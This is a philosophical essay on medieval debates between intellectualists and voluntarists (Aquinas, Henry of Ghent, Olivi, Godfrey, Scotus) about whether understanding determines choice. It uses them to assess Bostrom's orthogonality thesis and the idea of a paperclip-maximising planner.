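Aquinas holds that the intellect does not have to accept a truth that follows from first principles until it sees the proof. Similarly, some goods are necessarily connected with happiness, because through them a person holds fast to God, in whom alone true happiness consists. But the will does not hold to God of necessity until the vision of God makes that connection certain. A learned theologian may firmly believe that God is her happiness and still turn to something else, much as a student who trusts the textbook can doubt a theorem whose proof she has not followed. Someone who sees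 God in his essence can no longer turn away, and wills God as necessarily as everyone now wills happiness.

Aquinas held that no created intellect reaches this vision by its own natural powers, because God has to give it. Below the vision, he describes no degree of understanding at which a particular good begins to compel the will. He therefore does not treat the vision as the top of a scale of intelligence on which each step up brings a will closer to being unable to go wrong.

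### How each power moves the other

Aquinas says that the intellect moves the will and that the will also moves the intellect. He avoids a circle by using "move" in two senses. The intellect moves the will as an end does, by presenting something to want, in the way that a destination moves a traveller. The will moves the intellect as an agent does, by setting it to work. For example, people can choose whether to learn a skill, and learning is an act of the intellect.

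The will can do this because its object is the good in general, which includes the particular good of knowing the truth. Aquinas thinks that whatever aims at a general end directs the things that aim at particular ends under it. He compares the will to the leader of an army, who aims at the order of the whole army and therefore commands the captain who looks after a single company.

An obvious objection is that this leads to an infinite regress. To set the intellect to work, a person must will to think, and must first have understood that thinking would be good. If that understanding needed an earlier act of will, which needed an earlier act of understanding, and so on, nobody could ever start. Aquinas answers that although every act of will needs a prior apprehension, some apprehensions need no prior act of will, since something can strike a person as good before they have decided to consider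 it. The series therefore stops at the intellect, whose own starting point he traces to God.

Aquinas also argues that the will's first movement comes from outside it. A sick man who wants to recover thinks about how to do it, concludes that a doctor could help and then wants the doctor. His desire for health leads him, through deliberation, to want the means. But he did not always want to recover, so something must have started that desire. If he had deliberated his way to it from some earlier desire, the same question would arise about the earlier one. Aquinas concludes that only God can supply the first movement. A man can throw a stone upwards, but only what gives the stone its nature can make it fall naturally. Aquinas also argues that the will inclines towards the good in general, and that a particular cause cannot produce a general inclination.

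For Aquinas, God moves people towards the good in general, and they use their own reason to choose particular goods, though God sometimes moves a person by grace to will something definite. Mistaken choices therefore come from the person's own reasoning about particulars. Passion and character affect that reasoning, since things look different to an angry man than to a calm one.

### Whether Aquinas was a determinist

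*De malo* contains a question devoted to human choice, where Aquinas rejects in strong terms the opinion that people choose of necessity. In an Italian version of the question, *Quaestionaes disputatae De malo*, he calls it heretical, because it would leave nobody deserving reward or blame. Readers have doubted ever since that his own theory avoids it. Hoffmann and Michon reconstruct the worry as follows:

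1. If a person reaches the definitive judgement that she should do A now, she will choose A, and it is not up to her whether this link holds.
2. By the time she chooses, she has already made the judgement and cannot undo it.
3. So she cannot avoid choosing A.

Aquinas usually replies that only happiness and what is necessary for it compel the will, but this does not refute the argument. Someone can accept that job offers do not compel people in general and still hold that this woman, having judged that she should take this job, could not have refused it. Her upbringing and circumstances may have fixed her judgement too. Hoffmann and Michon concede that Aquinas's direct reply leaves this possibility open.

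His remarks on how judgement relates to choice also seem to conflict. In *De veritate*, an earlier set of disputed questions, he writes that "the will does not follow reason of necessity". A little later he says that a judgement about what to do now can never oppose the person's rational desire. One way to reconcile these claims is to say that a judgement becomes definitive only when the will settles on it.

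Modern scholars read Aquinas in very different ways. Jeffrey Hause reads him as a determinist, for whom the intellect determines the will and has no control over its own acts, since people cannot decide what to find convincing. Scott MacDonald replies that people can judge their own judgements and so revise them, but he does not explain why these higher judgements are not also inevitable. On David Gallagher's reading, the will helps determine what the intellect judges. Dewan, in *St. Thomas and the Causes of Free Choice*, asks whether this starts another endless series of acts of intellect and will.

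On Pasnau's reading of Aquinas, the will can reject a judgement that conflicts with a person's deeper commitments, but those commitments, together with the rest of the state of the universe, make one choice inevitable. People then differ from animals only in their psychology, because animals have no such higher-level beliefs and desires. But Aquinas draws a sharper contrast. In *De veritate*, he gives the example of a sheep that has to flee when it sees a wolf, whereas people can accept or resist what their passions suggest. Hoffmann and Michon also show that when Aquinas discusses other threats to free choice, such as God's foreknowledge or the influence of the stars, he always denies that choices are necessary and never redefines freedom so that necessary choices could count as free.

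Their own solution is that new considerations can always overturn practical reasoning. Suppose a woman needs to get from Boston to New York quickly. Flying is fastest, so she concludes that she should fly. If she adds that she wants to save money, she may conclude that she should drive, and if she adds that she ought to see more of her family, she may stay at home. Her first reasoning wasn't faulty, but it supported flying only as long as she considered nothing else, and nothing forced her to stop considering other things.

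Hoffmann and Michon make an exception for technical reasoning, which works within a fixed set of ends. A doctor whose only question is how to save a patient may find that the medical facts leave only one answer, and then her reasons do compel. An army doctor who wonders whether she is needed more urgently elsewhere has gone beyond medicine, and no fixed set of ends settles her question. She has to give some reasons more weight than others, and Hoffmann and Michon admit that nothing fully explains why she weights them as she does. A determinist will say that the account fails here, and Aquinas does not say how the weighting happens.

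Andrews, in *Free Will vs. Free Choice in Aquinas' De Malo*, argues that the usual options leave out Aquinas's view. Someone who runs a four-minute mile deserves a non-moral kind of credit that a running robot would not. Andrews thinks that for Aquinas this general kind of responsibility, unlike moral responsibility, does not require alternatives, although people do have them. By Andrews's strict definitions, Aquinas is a compatibilist, who thinks an act can be both free and determined, but he is not a determinist.

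Which reading is correct matters a great deal for blame, but less for whether intelligence improves values. On the determinist reading, a person with better final judgements will certainly choose better, while on Hoffmann and Michon's reading she might reopen the question and judge differently. Neither reading implies that more intelligent people make better final judgements.

### Whether people want everything as good

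Philosophers now call the second premise the guise of the good. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, defines it as the view that agents in some way think that whatever they desire or pursue is good. He also mentions a more radical version, which adds the converse, that people desire whatever they think is good. The converse would imply that moral knowledge motivates, but Aquinas does not seem to hold it, at least not without exception. He considers Augustine's complaint that the intellect flies ahead while desire follows slowly or not at all, and replies that this shows only that the intellect does not necessarily move the will.

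G. E. M. Anscombe, who revived the thesis in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything and just wants it. Anyone who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. He might see the mud as a symbol, or find it delightful, or want something to call his own. If he rejects every such suggestion, it is hard to understand him as wanting the mud at all. Anscombe concluded that wanting something involves seeing it as desirable in some way.

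One objection is that her example depends on particular attractions, not on goodness. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* reports Kieran Setiya's argument that seeing an action as good is not enough to make it intelligible. If the man said only that the mud was good, his listeners would not understand him any better. Aquinas could accept this, since he thinks there are many kinds of good and an ordinary thing is always good in some particular respect. The man would still have to say in what respect the mud is good.

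David Velleman's objection is more serious. In the article that gave the thesis its present name, he argues that desire presents its object as something to bring about, which is different from presenting it as good. Someone in despair may even be drawn to an act because it is bad. After a humiliating day, for example, a man might tear up his late wife's letters precisely because he treasures them. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, counts Velleman, Setiya, Michael Stocker and Rosalind Hursthouse among the critics, who roughly agree that human action is not always as straightforward as the thesis suggests. Hursthouse's cases include a person who gouges the eyes out of a photograph of someone she hates, with no further purpose.

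Defenders usually look for a good that the critic has missed. The man with the letters may want relief, or to feel for a moment that nothing can hurt him. Anscombe treated Satan's line in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good", this way, suggesting that Satan finds his own unsubmissive will good. Velleman complained that such a Satan is still at heart a lover of the good. But Aquinas would have accepted this as an accurate description of his view, since he thought even the worst agent wants something that appears good to it.

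The problem with this strategy is that a defender who counts every satisfaction as a good can't be refuted, and the thesis then has little content. Bernard Williams, according to Orsi in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, made the related point that it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking of it as good. A man may want to finish the boat in his garage because it is his boat, without having any opinion about whether finishing it would be good. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, responds to Velleman's challenge and defends the thesis mainly for actions that people do for reasons. A reason to do something is a fact that shows some value in doing it, so a person who acts for what she takes to be a reason sees some value in her action.

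A restriction like Raz's suits Aquinas, whose premise concerns the will and not every desire. Infants and dogs want things without an idea of goodness, and Aquinas attributes their wants to sense appetite. He can say the same of a person whose rage has completely overwhelmed her reason, since he denies that she is willing anything. The man with the letters is harder for Aquinas to explain, because he knows what he is doing. The desire for relief probably explains most such cases, but it is less clear that it has to explain all of them.

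### Counting paperclips

A person could easily will to count paperclips under the aspect of the good. Counting may calm her, someone may be paying her, or she may want to know how many there are. Aquinas lists knowledge of the truth among the things people want by nature. If she sees nothing good in counting them and cannot stop, he would probably doubt that she is acting from will.

She could even make paperclips the centre of her life. Earlier in the *Summa*, Aquinas says that everyone wants complete fulfilment, but some people look for it in riches and others in pleasure. He compares this with taste, since everyone enjoys sweetness, but one person likes the sweetness of wine best and another that of honey. Someone who looked for complete fulfilment in paperclips would still be seeking what everyone seeks, but she would be badly mistaken about where to find it. Because paperclips so obviously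 lack most of what is good, she would have plenty of opportunities to notice her mistake, though nothing would force her to.

Unlike the paperclip enthusiast, the paperclip maximiser, as Yudkowsky describes it, doesn't need to judge that paperclips are good in order to plan. It is more like the sheep, because it has one fixed end, however inventive it is about means. All its reasoning is technical in Hoffmann and Michon's sense, like that of a doctor who could never ask whether to go on being a doctor. Aquinas's argument gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible. It implies that his claims about what every will wants don't apply to the machine, because the machine has no will. His claim that only God can cause a will supports the same conclusion, but only for those who accept its theological premises.

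Aquinas could still disagree with Bostrom in one way. He held that anything with an intellect also has a will. If very advanced planning required an intellect in his sense, one able to consider what is good in general, then a superintelligent planner would have a will too, and its ultimate end would be the complete good. But he gives no argument that skill in planning requires such an intellect.

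If an agent has a will, Aquinas's claim fixes the general form of its ultimate end, which is its complete good. The agent cannot want its own misery as misery, or want anything else without seeing some good in it, so some combinations of intelligence and final goal are impossible for it. But the claim leaves open what the agent takes its complete good to be, and it does not imply that each gain in intelligence improves the agent's choices. A more intelligent person sees more of what is wrong with a bad plan but can also find more reasons for it. For example, a human director of the port who was considerably more intelligent than the last one might understand better what the villagers stood to lose, and also think of better reasons for moving them.

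## Aquinas on cleverness, prudence and the causes of wrongdoing

A port director who is good at finding arguments for clearing a village is intelligent in one sense but may be seriously deficient in another. Aquinas took this distinction from Aristotle, who in *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever aim a person has, from practical wisdom, which also requires the aim to be good. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being a good person. Aquinas calls practical wisdom "prudence", meaning sound judgement about how to act for good ends, though the word now suggests caution or careful saving.

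### Skills that a bad person can have

For Aquinas, a virtue is a settled quality that makes a person good and makes what they do good. Intellectual virtues improve a person's reason, and moral virtues such as justice and temperance improve what the person wants. In New Advent's *The intellectual virtues*, a translation of another question from the *Summa*, he explains that most intellectual virtues only make someone able to do a thing well. A geometer's proof is just as good if she is furious when she writes it, and knowing geometry does not incline her to use it. The same is true of art, which for Aquinas includes any skill in making things. A carpenter earns praise as a carpenter for the quality of his tables, whatever his motives, but he also needs justice to do honest work for his customers.

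Deliberate mistakes show how prudence differs from skill. A carpenter who makes a crooked table on purpose is a better carpenter than one who cannot make a straight one, but someone who does wrong on purpose is less prudent than someone who does it by accident. Aquinas explains this in New Advent's *Prudence, considered in itself* by dividing prudence into three acts. A prudent person looks for possible courses of action, judges which is best, and then "commands", or puts the judgement into practice. Commanding is the main task of prudence, so a man who correctly works out that he should apologise to his brother, but never does, has failed at that task.

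Aquinas accepts that people might call a skilled thief prudent, much as they call him "a good robber". He calls this false prudence, because the thief chooses suitable means to an end that only appears good. A merchant or a ship's captain who plans well has true but imperfect prudence, because trade and sailing are good ends but are only part of life. Perfect prudence concerns the good of a person's whole life, and no wicked person has it. On this account, a human director who ran the docks efficiently would have imperfect prudence, which both good and wicked people can have, so no one could judge her character from her efficiency.

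A person can be prudent without being especially clever. Aquinas says that people who seem simple because they lack worldly cunning may still reason well about everything they need to do to live virtuously.

### Why prudence depends on good desires

Aquinas counts planning as prudence only when its end is good, so his definition excludes the robber. In New Advent's *The difference between moral and intellectual virtues*, he also argues that prudent people are good because of how people come to judge well.

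Practical reasoning starts from ends, so it goes wrong if a person misjudges them. Aquinas thinks everyone naturally understands some general principles, including that they should do no evil. But in a particular situation, a strong desire can make something look good that a person would otherwise recognise as bad. To judge reliably in such situations, people need settled desires for the right ends. A carpenter can have his skill without being virtuous, because judging whether a table is straight does not depend on desire in this way.

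*The Moral Virtues*, a chapter on Aquinas's ethics, observes that whatever flatters an ambitious man's pride will seem good to him, while a humble man will approve of what agrees with humility. It adds that a coachman cannot steer well without well-trained horses. The comparison slightly understates Aquinas's view, because badly trained desires also distort what a person sees as worth doing, while a coachman with badly trained horses can still see the road.

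Good desires are not enough without prudence either. Aquinas compares someone with strong good inclinations and poor judgement to a blind horse, which falls harder the faster it runs. A generous man who cannot recognise a swindler will lose more money the more generous he is.

### Ignorance, passion and malice

Aquinas traces wrongdoing to three sources: ignorance in the intellect, passion in the sense appetite and malice in the will. He calls them causes of sin, but in *Thomas Aquinas on Moral Wrongdoing* McCluskey points out that he also recognises a philosophical sense of "sin", meaning a violation of the order of reason. She argues that his theory can be put in secular terms without distortion.

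Socrates attributed all wrongdoing to ignorance. Aquinas replies that this would be right if desires obeyed reason as a healthy hand does, since perfect reasoning would then be enough to make people act well. But he thinks desires can resist reason, as free citizens can resist their ruler. Whether more intelligence would prevent a wrong act therefore depends on what caused the act.

Ignorance looks like the easiest cause of wrongdoing to cure. Aquinas says that a man holds back from parricide because he knows that killing one's father is wrong and that the person in front of him is his father. If he lacks either piece of knowledge, he may do it, and a more intelligent man might have worked out what was missing. But if he would have killed the man even with that knowledge, he acts *in* ignorance but not *through* it.

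In another of Aquinas's examples, a man hits someone without realising that the victim will hit back. He would not have done it if he had known. That knowledge would have prevented the blow without making him a better person, and a cleverer man might have picked a weaker victim. Aquinas adds that people sometimes stay ignorant on purpose so that they can sin more freely. A manager who suspects that his factory is poisoning a river may avoid seeing the test results, and intelligence could make him better at avoiding them.

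Passion is harder to cure because the person already has the relevant knowledge. Aquinas uses the example of fornication, but adultery works in the same way. Suppose a married man on a work trip believes that adultery is always wrong. A colleague invites him to her room. Two lines of reasoning are open to him:

- Adultery is wrong, and this would be adultery, so he should refuse.
- Pleasure is worth pursuing, and this would be pleasant, so he should accept.

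His desire keeps him from completing the first line of reasoning, and he acts on the second. He still holds his general belief about adultery, just as a mathematician still knows geometry while thinking about lunch, but he does not apply it to what he is about to do. Aquinas says that passion can cause this by distracting a person, by inclining them towards the opposite of what they know, or by changing the body, as drink does.

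One objection is that the man might say aloud, as he accepts, that he knows he shouldn't. Aquinas answers that a drunk can also say profound things without being fit to judge them, and that inwardly the man thinks he must go ahead. This is probably true of some people who give in to temptation, but others seem to understand perfectly well what they are doing.

More intelligence would not give the man a missing fact, and he could already answer questions about the ethics of marriage correctly. It might help him foresee the temptation earlier in the evening and go home, but it might equally help him invent an excuse or hide the affair from his wife. On Aquinas's view, he chiefly lacks temperance, the virtue that would have made the invitation less attractive.

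Aquinas uses "malice" to mean knowingly choosing to do wrong for the sake of something one loves more, not spite. In *Malice as a Cause of Sin*, also from the *Summa*, he says that a will is disordered when it loves a lesser good more than a greater one. A man may knowingly agree to lose a leg because he loves his life more. In the same way, someone who loves money more than justice may knowingly commit an injustice to get rich, even though he would prefer to get the money justly. He still wants something that appears good to him, as Aquinas thinks everyone must.

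Aquinas finds a kind of ignorance even here. The man knows that the act is wrong, but he does not know that he ought not to accept this wrong for that gain. Aquinas says that the ignorance found in every evil person results from the passion or habit that inclines them to sin, and does not cause the sin. The man misjudges what the money is worth because he loves it too much, so more information or better thinking would not remove the cause.

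Aquinas compares wrongdoing from passion to an illness that comes and goes, and wrongdoing from malice to a chronic one. The adulterer's general aims are still good, and he is likely to regret what he did once the desire passes. The man who puts money above justice is wrong about the end itself, so of the three he comes closest to having a bad final goal, and greater skill at planning would mostly help him get richer.

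Intelligence could even make malice worse in one respect. Aquinas says that some people avoid wrongdoing only because they fear hell, and that if they lose this fear they will sin without restraint. Similarly, a port director who leaves the village alone only because she fears prosecution might clear it once she is clever enough to find a loophole.

### What Aquinas can grant to Bostrom

Cleverness covers most of what Bostrom means by "intelligence", and the knowledge and technical skills that Aquinas counts as intellectual virtues cover much of the rest. Aquinas holds that a wicked person can have all of these, so he must accept that a human being can be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense and still have bad aims. Nothing in his account implies that a robbery is harder to plan than an honest business, or that there is a limit to how skilled a robber can become.

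Aquinas's argument falls well short of establishing the whole orthogonality thesis. He is discussing human beings, who all want happiness, and his robber steals because he expects the proceeds to help make him happy. The argument does not show that a mind could have making paperclips as its only final goal. But it removes one reason for expecting very intelligent machines to be good, namely that anything so skilled at planning must be wise.

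A superintelligence with prudence would be good, so simply asserting that a superintelligence would have prudence assumes what needs to be proved. The port machine might predict very accurately what a prudent person would say about clearing the village, just as a burglar can predict what a jury would say about him. Neither prediction amounts to prudence, which requires the agent to make the judgement its own and act on it.

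### Whether knowledge or virtue comes first

Aquinas says that nobody can have moral virtue without prudence, or prudence without moral virtue. This looks circular, since it is hard to see how anyone could acquire either one without already having the other.

Aquinas answers that a person has to grasp an end before wanting it, but has to want it before reasoning about how to achieve it. Prudence concerns the means. The ends of the moral virtues come from what he calls *synderesis*, a natural grasp of the first principles of action, which people have before they are either prudent or virtuous. Horner (2000), in *The Seeds of Virtue*, begins with Aquinas's remark that naturally known principles are the seeds of both intellectual and moral virtues, and interprets practical thought in Aquinas as using reason to make the general good specific in a particular action. On that reading, some moral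 knowledge comes before virtue, and virtue helps a person to apply it.

This answers the charge only in part, because Aquinas also says that general principles are not enough and that people need good habits to judge particular ends correctly. He still has to explain how people acquire their first good habits, and he supplies some of the materials for an explanation. People can do good deeds on someone else's advice, although he thinks such deeds are not yet quite perfect. They can also resist their passions while still feeling them strongly, though he ranks this below virtue. Prudence itself grows through teaching, experience and practice in acting on good judgements. A child might share her toys at first because her father tells her to, later because she sees that it is fair, and eventually without much reluctance. Her judgement and her desires could improve together in small steps, without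 either having to be complete before the other begins.

Aquinas also has a theological answer, that God can give prudence directly. He thinks baptised infants have it as a disposition but cannot use it yet.

So moral knowledge both helps to produce virtue and depends on it. People start with only a few general principles, and they judge particular cases reliably only if they have good desires, which take training. Aquinas says that people learn the more specific principles of conduct through experience or teaching. A clever child brought up by robbers would therefore know that she should do no evil, but she would have to learn from the robbers what counts as evil.

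## The objection that understanding would compel choice

A child whom robbers brought up did not choose her teachers. If they taught her that travellers can easily spare their money, robbing one may seem to her the best thing to do. Many theologians after Aquinas feared that intellectualism made all wrongdoing like hers. As Hoffmann describes it, their worry runs roughly as follows:

1. People do not control what appears best to them.
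2. If their choices necessarily follow what appears best, they do not control their choices either.
3. Sin is a voluntary failure, but a miscalculation about what is best is an involuntary one.
4. So if every bad choice comes from a miscalculation, nobody deserves blame for choosing badly.

Many modern philosophers would reject the second step, because they think a person can control a choice that earlier causes made inevitable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Free Will* says that all medieval accounts of freedom rule this out. As we have seen, though, some scholars read Aquinas differently.

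Another reply is that people have some control over how things appear to them, because their earlier choices shape their habits and passions. A man who insults a friend while drunk may not know what he is saying, but he chose to drink. This reply moves the blame from the present act to an earlier one. Whitehouse (2022), in *Peter of John Olivi’s Case against Aquinas’s Explanation of the Causes*, finds it in both Aristotle and Aquinas.

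But the earlier choice also followed what seemed best at the time. Going back far enough leads to a first bad choice, with no earlier fault behind it. Aristotle did not have to explain such a choice, because he thought the world had no beginning and had always contained evil. Christian theologians believed that everyone was originally good and that some then sinned, with no ignorance, passion or bad habit to lead them into it. The Franciscan Peter John Olivi (1248–1298) argued that if a blameless error caused Adam's first sin, then God punished him and all his descendants unjustly. The problem does not depend on Adam, since every child also makes a first bad choice.

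### The condemnations of 1270 and 1277

In 1270 the bishop of Paris, Stephen Tempier, condemned a short list of propositions. One was that the human will wills and chooses necessarily. Another was that free decision is a passive power that is necessarily moved by a desirable object. Whitehouse suspects that Aquinas partly concealed his real views because these two propositions were condemned. This is possible, but Aquinas may have meant what he wrote when he called the first one heretical.

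On 7 March 1277, after consulting sixteen theologians, Tempier prohibited 219 more propositions that masters were discussing in the arts faculty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277* reports that historians still disagree about his motives and targets. Tempier, who calls himself Stephanus in *Opiniones ducentae undeviginti Sigeri de Brabantia, Boetii de Dacia aliorumque*, threatened to excommunicate anyone who taught the propositions, or who heard them taught and did not report it within seven days.

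Several of the articles concern the will. According to one, knowledge necessitates the human will just as it necessitates an animal's appetite. According to another, the will cannot refrain from what reason dictates, and this necessity comes from the will's own nature, not from force. Aquinas had said something similar about the desire for happiness, but not about everything that reason recommends.

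A third article comes close to accepting the conclusion of the responsibility argument. It holds that once a person has concluded what to do, the will is no longer free, and that the law punishes people only to correct their ignorance and to teach others. On this view, a judge sends a thief to prison to teach a lesson, and has no reason to do so if a book would teach it equally well.

The best-known article of this group is "if reason is right, the will is also right". Tempier gave two reasons for condemning it. The first was that it contradicts Augustine's remark, which Aquinas also discussed, that desire can lag behind the intellect. Augustine was commenting on a verse of the Psalms, "my soul longed to desire". The second reason was that, if the article were true, people would need only knowledge, and not God's grace, to have an upright will. Tempier attributed this error to Pelagius, a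 monk whom Augustine had opposed for teaching that people can become good by their own efforts.

A bishop's condemnation does not show that a proposition is false, but the second reason can be restated without theology. If correct reasoning were enough for a good will, someone who had mastered ethics would need no practice in resisting temptation. Aquinas did not believe this either. Whitehouse nevertheless counts the article among those that resemble Aquinas's views, and finds it hard to tell whether Tempier meant to include him in the condemnation.

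### The formula of the Paris masters

Giles of Rome, an Augustinian friar, also had teachings condemned in 1277. The Church examined him again in 1285. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giles of Rome* says that he recanted only part of what it had condemned and was allowed to teach again. In connection with his return, the Paris masters of theology accepted the formula that there is no malice in the will without error or ignorance in reason.

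The masters' proposition looks almost the same as the article Tempier had condemned. If right reason always comes with a right will, then a bad will never comes with right reason, which is nearly what the masters accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry of Ghent* gives their proposition in the same Latin words as the condemned article. The words "or ignorance" make the masters' version slightly weaker, since a person can fail to think of something without making a mistake.

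In 1286 Henry of Ghent, who had been one of Tempier's sixteen advisers, proposed a way to reconcile the two. He read the masters' proposition as claiming only that whenever the will is bad, reason is at fault at the same time, not that the fault in reason makes the will bad. An official who accepts a bribe may tell himself that nobody will suffer, but he may believe this because he wants the money. If someone corrected him, he might quickly find another excuse.

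Henry's reading removes the contradiction, but it also removes most of the formula's practical value for anyone who hopes to improve people by improving their reasoning. If the fault in reason accompanies a bad choice without causing it, correcting the fault does not correct the choice, just as cooling a thermometer does not cure a fever. The intellectualists needed the stronger claim that the fault in reason comes first and explains the bad choice.

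### Henry's servant with a lamp

Henry of Ghent had already argued in 1276 that the will is a higher power than the intellect. His disputation, translated in *Henry of Ghent on the Primacy of the Will*, compares the two powers by their best dispositions, their acts and their objects. The will's best disposition is charity, which he ranks above wisdom. Its act carries a person towards the thing loved as it is in itself, whereas the intellect takes in only a likeness of what it knows. He concludes that loving God is better than knowing God, though he grants that knowing a stone is better than loving one. The will's object is the good without qualification, while the intellect's object is truth, which is the intellect's particular good.

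An obvious objection is that judgement directs the will, and whatever directs is higher than what it directs. Henry answers that there are two ways of directing. The will directs the intellect by authority, as a lord directs a servant. The intellect directs the will as a servant directs his master at night, by carrying a light ahead of him so that the master does not stumble. The master can send the servant away, just as the will can make the intellect stop considering something.

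Aquinas also held that the intellect moves the will only by presenting an end, but Henry goes further and calls this kind of movement metaphorical. In his view, the known good attracts the person, but reason does not, strictly speaking, move the will. He still thinks that nobody can will what they do not know, so the will needs the intellect to present its options. But when the intellect presents two, the will can choose the one that reason judges worse.

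The comparison illustrates Henry's position but does not prove it, since an intellectualist could say that the master has to follow the servant's guidance. It partly resembles Bostrom's picture of intelligence, which also serves an aim it does not set. But unlike a paperclip maximiser, whose goal is fixed, Henry's master can decide where to go.

### Olivi's appeal to experience

Olivi wrote his main discussion of free choice within a year of the 1277 condemnation. In an example Whitehouse reports, Olivi describes a theologian who is an expert in divine law and in the virtues and vices, yet steals, kills or fornicates. Olivi asks whether this man could have been thinking, even as he acted, that his act was against God's law and reason. He advises readers to check whether Aristotle ever proved otherwise, and to consult their own experience of doing wrong. Olivi writes that if Aristotle meant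 that ignorance and mistaken judgement always come before sin, his view is "simply heretical" for a Christian.

Olivi could still explain why a wrongdoer seems to have lost some kind of understanding. He held that people can know something is wrong by reasoning or by faith, and can also sense it, as the tongue tastes bitterness. Wrongdoing dulls this taste but leaves the other knowledge intact, just as someone who gives up bodily pleasures still knows what they are. The theologian who steals for the tenth time could therefore lecture on theft as well as ever, yet feel no disgust at it. This seems more plausible than saying he has forgotten what theft is, although Aquinas could reply that a man without that taste misjudges what his theft is worth.

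Olivi's most general argument starts from everyday attitudes. John Marenbon explains in the Revista Española de Filosofía Medieval (2024) that Olivi lists seven pairs, including anger and mercy, friendship and enmity, and gratitude and ingratitude. People are grateful to a neighbour who returns a lost purse, but not to the wind that blows it back. Olivi argues that such attitudes would make no sense without free will, and that attitudes that make people better cannot rest on a complete falsehood.

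The second claim is weaker, since a useful belief can be false. Bonnie Kent, in Peking University's *Freedom and Responsibility in Medieval Thought* (2012), compares Olivi with the twentieth-century philosopher Peter Strawson, who also started from attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Strawson concluded that the truth or falsity of determinism makes no difference to these attitudes, whereas Olivi thought determinism impossible.

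Olivi also demanded more of freedom than most of his predecessors had. Suppose a woman is leaving a lamp unlit and could decide a moment later to light it. Most theologians thought this was enough for her to be free. Olivi objected that, on their view, she cannot will otherwise now, and she cannot yet make the next moment's choice. When that moment becomes the present, she will again be unable to will otherwise, so she will never have both options at once. He concluded that even while she wills one thing, she has the power not to will it. Marenbon thinks this is a demanding requirement, and traces it to Olivi's belief that the will is a first cause which nothing else moves. Scotus later adopted a similar view.

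If Olivi is right, no judgement, however complete, can compel a choice. He even held that every created will keeps a remote power to sin. Kent explains that, in Olivi's view, not even God could make a creature that was both free and essentially unable to sin. Grace alone prevents the blessed in heaven from ever using their power to sin.

### Godfrey's reply

Godfrey of Fontaines, a Paris theologian and the strictest intellectualist of the three, thought Henry and Olivi were defending something impossible. His argument rests on Aristotle's principle that whatever is moved is moved by something else. Cold water can become hot, but it cannot heat itself, because it lacks the heat it would need. Likewise, a will that has not yet chosen is able to choose but is not choosing, so something else must move it. Godfrey held that this is the object, as the intellect presents it. He saw no reason to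 give up a basic principle of metaphysics for one power of the soul.

Henry answered that the principle applies only to material things. He ranked things on a scale of perfection from matter, which moves nothing, to God, who is wholly active, and thought that the difference between mover and moved shrinks toward the top. In the will, which he placed just below God, the difference is slight enough for the will to move itself. He later added that the will contains its act "virtually", meaning that it has the power to produce the act without already performing it. Medieval writers thought that the sun heats things in this way without being hot. Virtual containment shows how the will might move itself, but it doesn't explain why it does so at one moment and not another. Henry's use of this scale is also unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that the will is an exception.

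Giles of Rome looked for a middle position. He agreed with Godfrey that the object sets the will in motion, but held that the will determines itself to one thing or another.

Intellectualists also had an argument that does not depend on Aristotle's physics. Suppose a woman judges that, all things considered, she should sit with a sick friend, but she goes to a party instead. If she went because the party would be fun, an intellectualist will say that going must have seemed better to her when she left. If nothing made the party seem better, then she acted for no reason, and what she did was more like a twitch than a choice. Nobody blames a person for a twitch, so the voluntarists would have lost the responsibility they set out to protect.

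Olivi considered an opponent's similar demand that every choice have a cause explaining why the person preferred one thing to another. He accepted this if the cause could be the will's own power, but denied that it had to be a motive that settles the matter in advance. The same option can look better in one respect and worse in another, and often neither option looks better. When people say they chose something because it pleased them, they usually mean the choice was up to them. If a feeling had overcome them, they would say that fear drove them to it or that passion seduced them. Olivi added that God could have created a different world just as good as this one. If every choice needed a deciding reason, God could not have chosen between the two.

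This answers part of the charge. The woman had a reason for going to the party, even if she thought it the weaker one, so she did not act blindly. But Olivi offers no further reason why she acted on it rather than the stronger one, and he doesn't think there has to be one.

Intellectualists face a similar problem. According to Hoffmann, Godfrey held that people can still have alternatives when the necessity is only conditional. If the woman judges the party best, she must go, but she might have judged differently. To blame her, Godfrey has to say that she had some control over her judgement. If her earlier thoughts completely determined it, the responsibility argument applies to those thoughts. If they did not, something about her judgement remains unexplained.

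Gaps like these fit Hoffmann's finding that, in the accounts of authors on both sides, thought only partly explains free choice. He also finds that no defect of thought fully explains evil choices in these accounts, though most of the authors believed that something goes wrong in a person's thinking whenever they sin.

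## Scotus on the desire for advantage and the desire for justice

Godfrey and Olivi each left something about free choice unexplained. Scotus thought nobody should expect a complete explanation, because a will is a different kind of cause from everything else in the world. He also argued that a will needs more than a desire for happiness before it can do wrong.

### Natures and wills

Aristotle divided powers into rational and irrational ones. Marenbon (2024) explains in *Robert Grosseteste, Peter John Olivi and John Duns Scotus on Freedom* that fire can only heat things, but a person who has learned medicine can make someone well or ill. Scotus argues in question 15 of book IX of his *Questions on the Metaphysics* that having more than one possible effect is the wrong test of a rational power, since the sun melts ice and hardens mud without choosing to do either.

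Scotus distinguishes two kinds of power, natures and wills, by how they come to act. When the conditions are right and nothing interferes, a nature has to act, and in one particular way, whereas a will in exactly the same conditions can act, refrain or do the opposite. Nielsen (2007), in *Part V* of a series of blog posts on Scotus, treats self-determination as central to this distinction.

By this test the intellect is a nature. Someone who understands what "whole" and "part" mean cannot help agreeing that a whole is greater than its part. She can think about something else, but only by using her will to direct her thoughts. Scotus concludes that only the will is a rational power in the full sense, and that the intellect counts as one only because it shows the will its options. He uses "rational" in Aristotle's sense, for a power over opposites, and does not mean that the will is good at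 reasoning.

The port machine's planning would also be a nature, since the same data and goal always lead it to the same plan. Greater intelligence would improve the plans but would not make the planner a will. Adding a random number generator would not make it a will either, because the machine would have no more control over the number than the sun has over the mud.

Godfrey had objected that something undetermined cannot set itself in motion. Scotus replies that a thing can be undetermined in two ways. Clay lacks a particular shape and needs a potter to supply one, whereas the will lacks nothing and has more than enough power for either act. Scotus says the only reason it chooses one act over the other is that it is a will, just as heat heats because it is heat.

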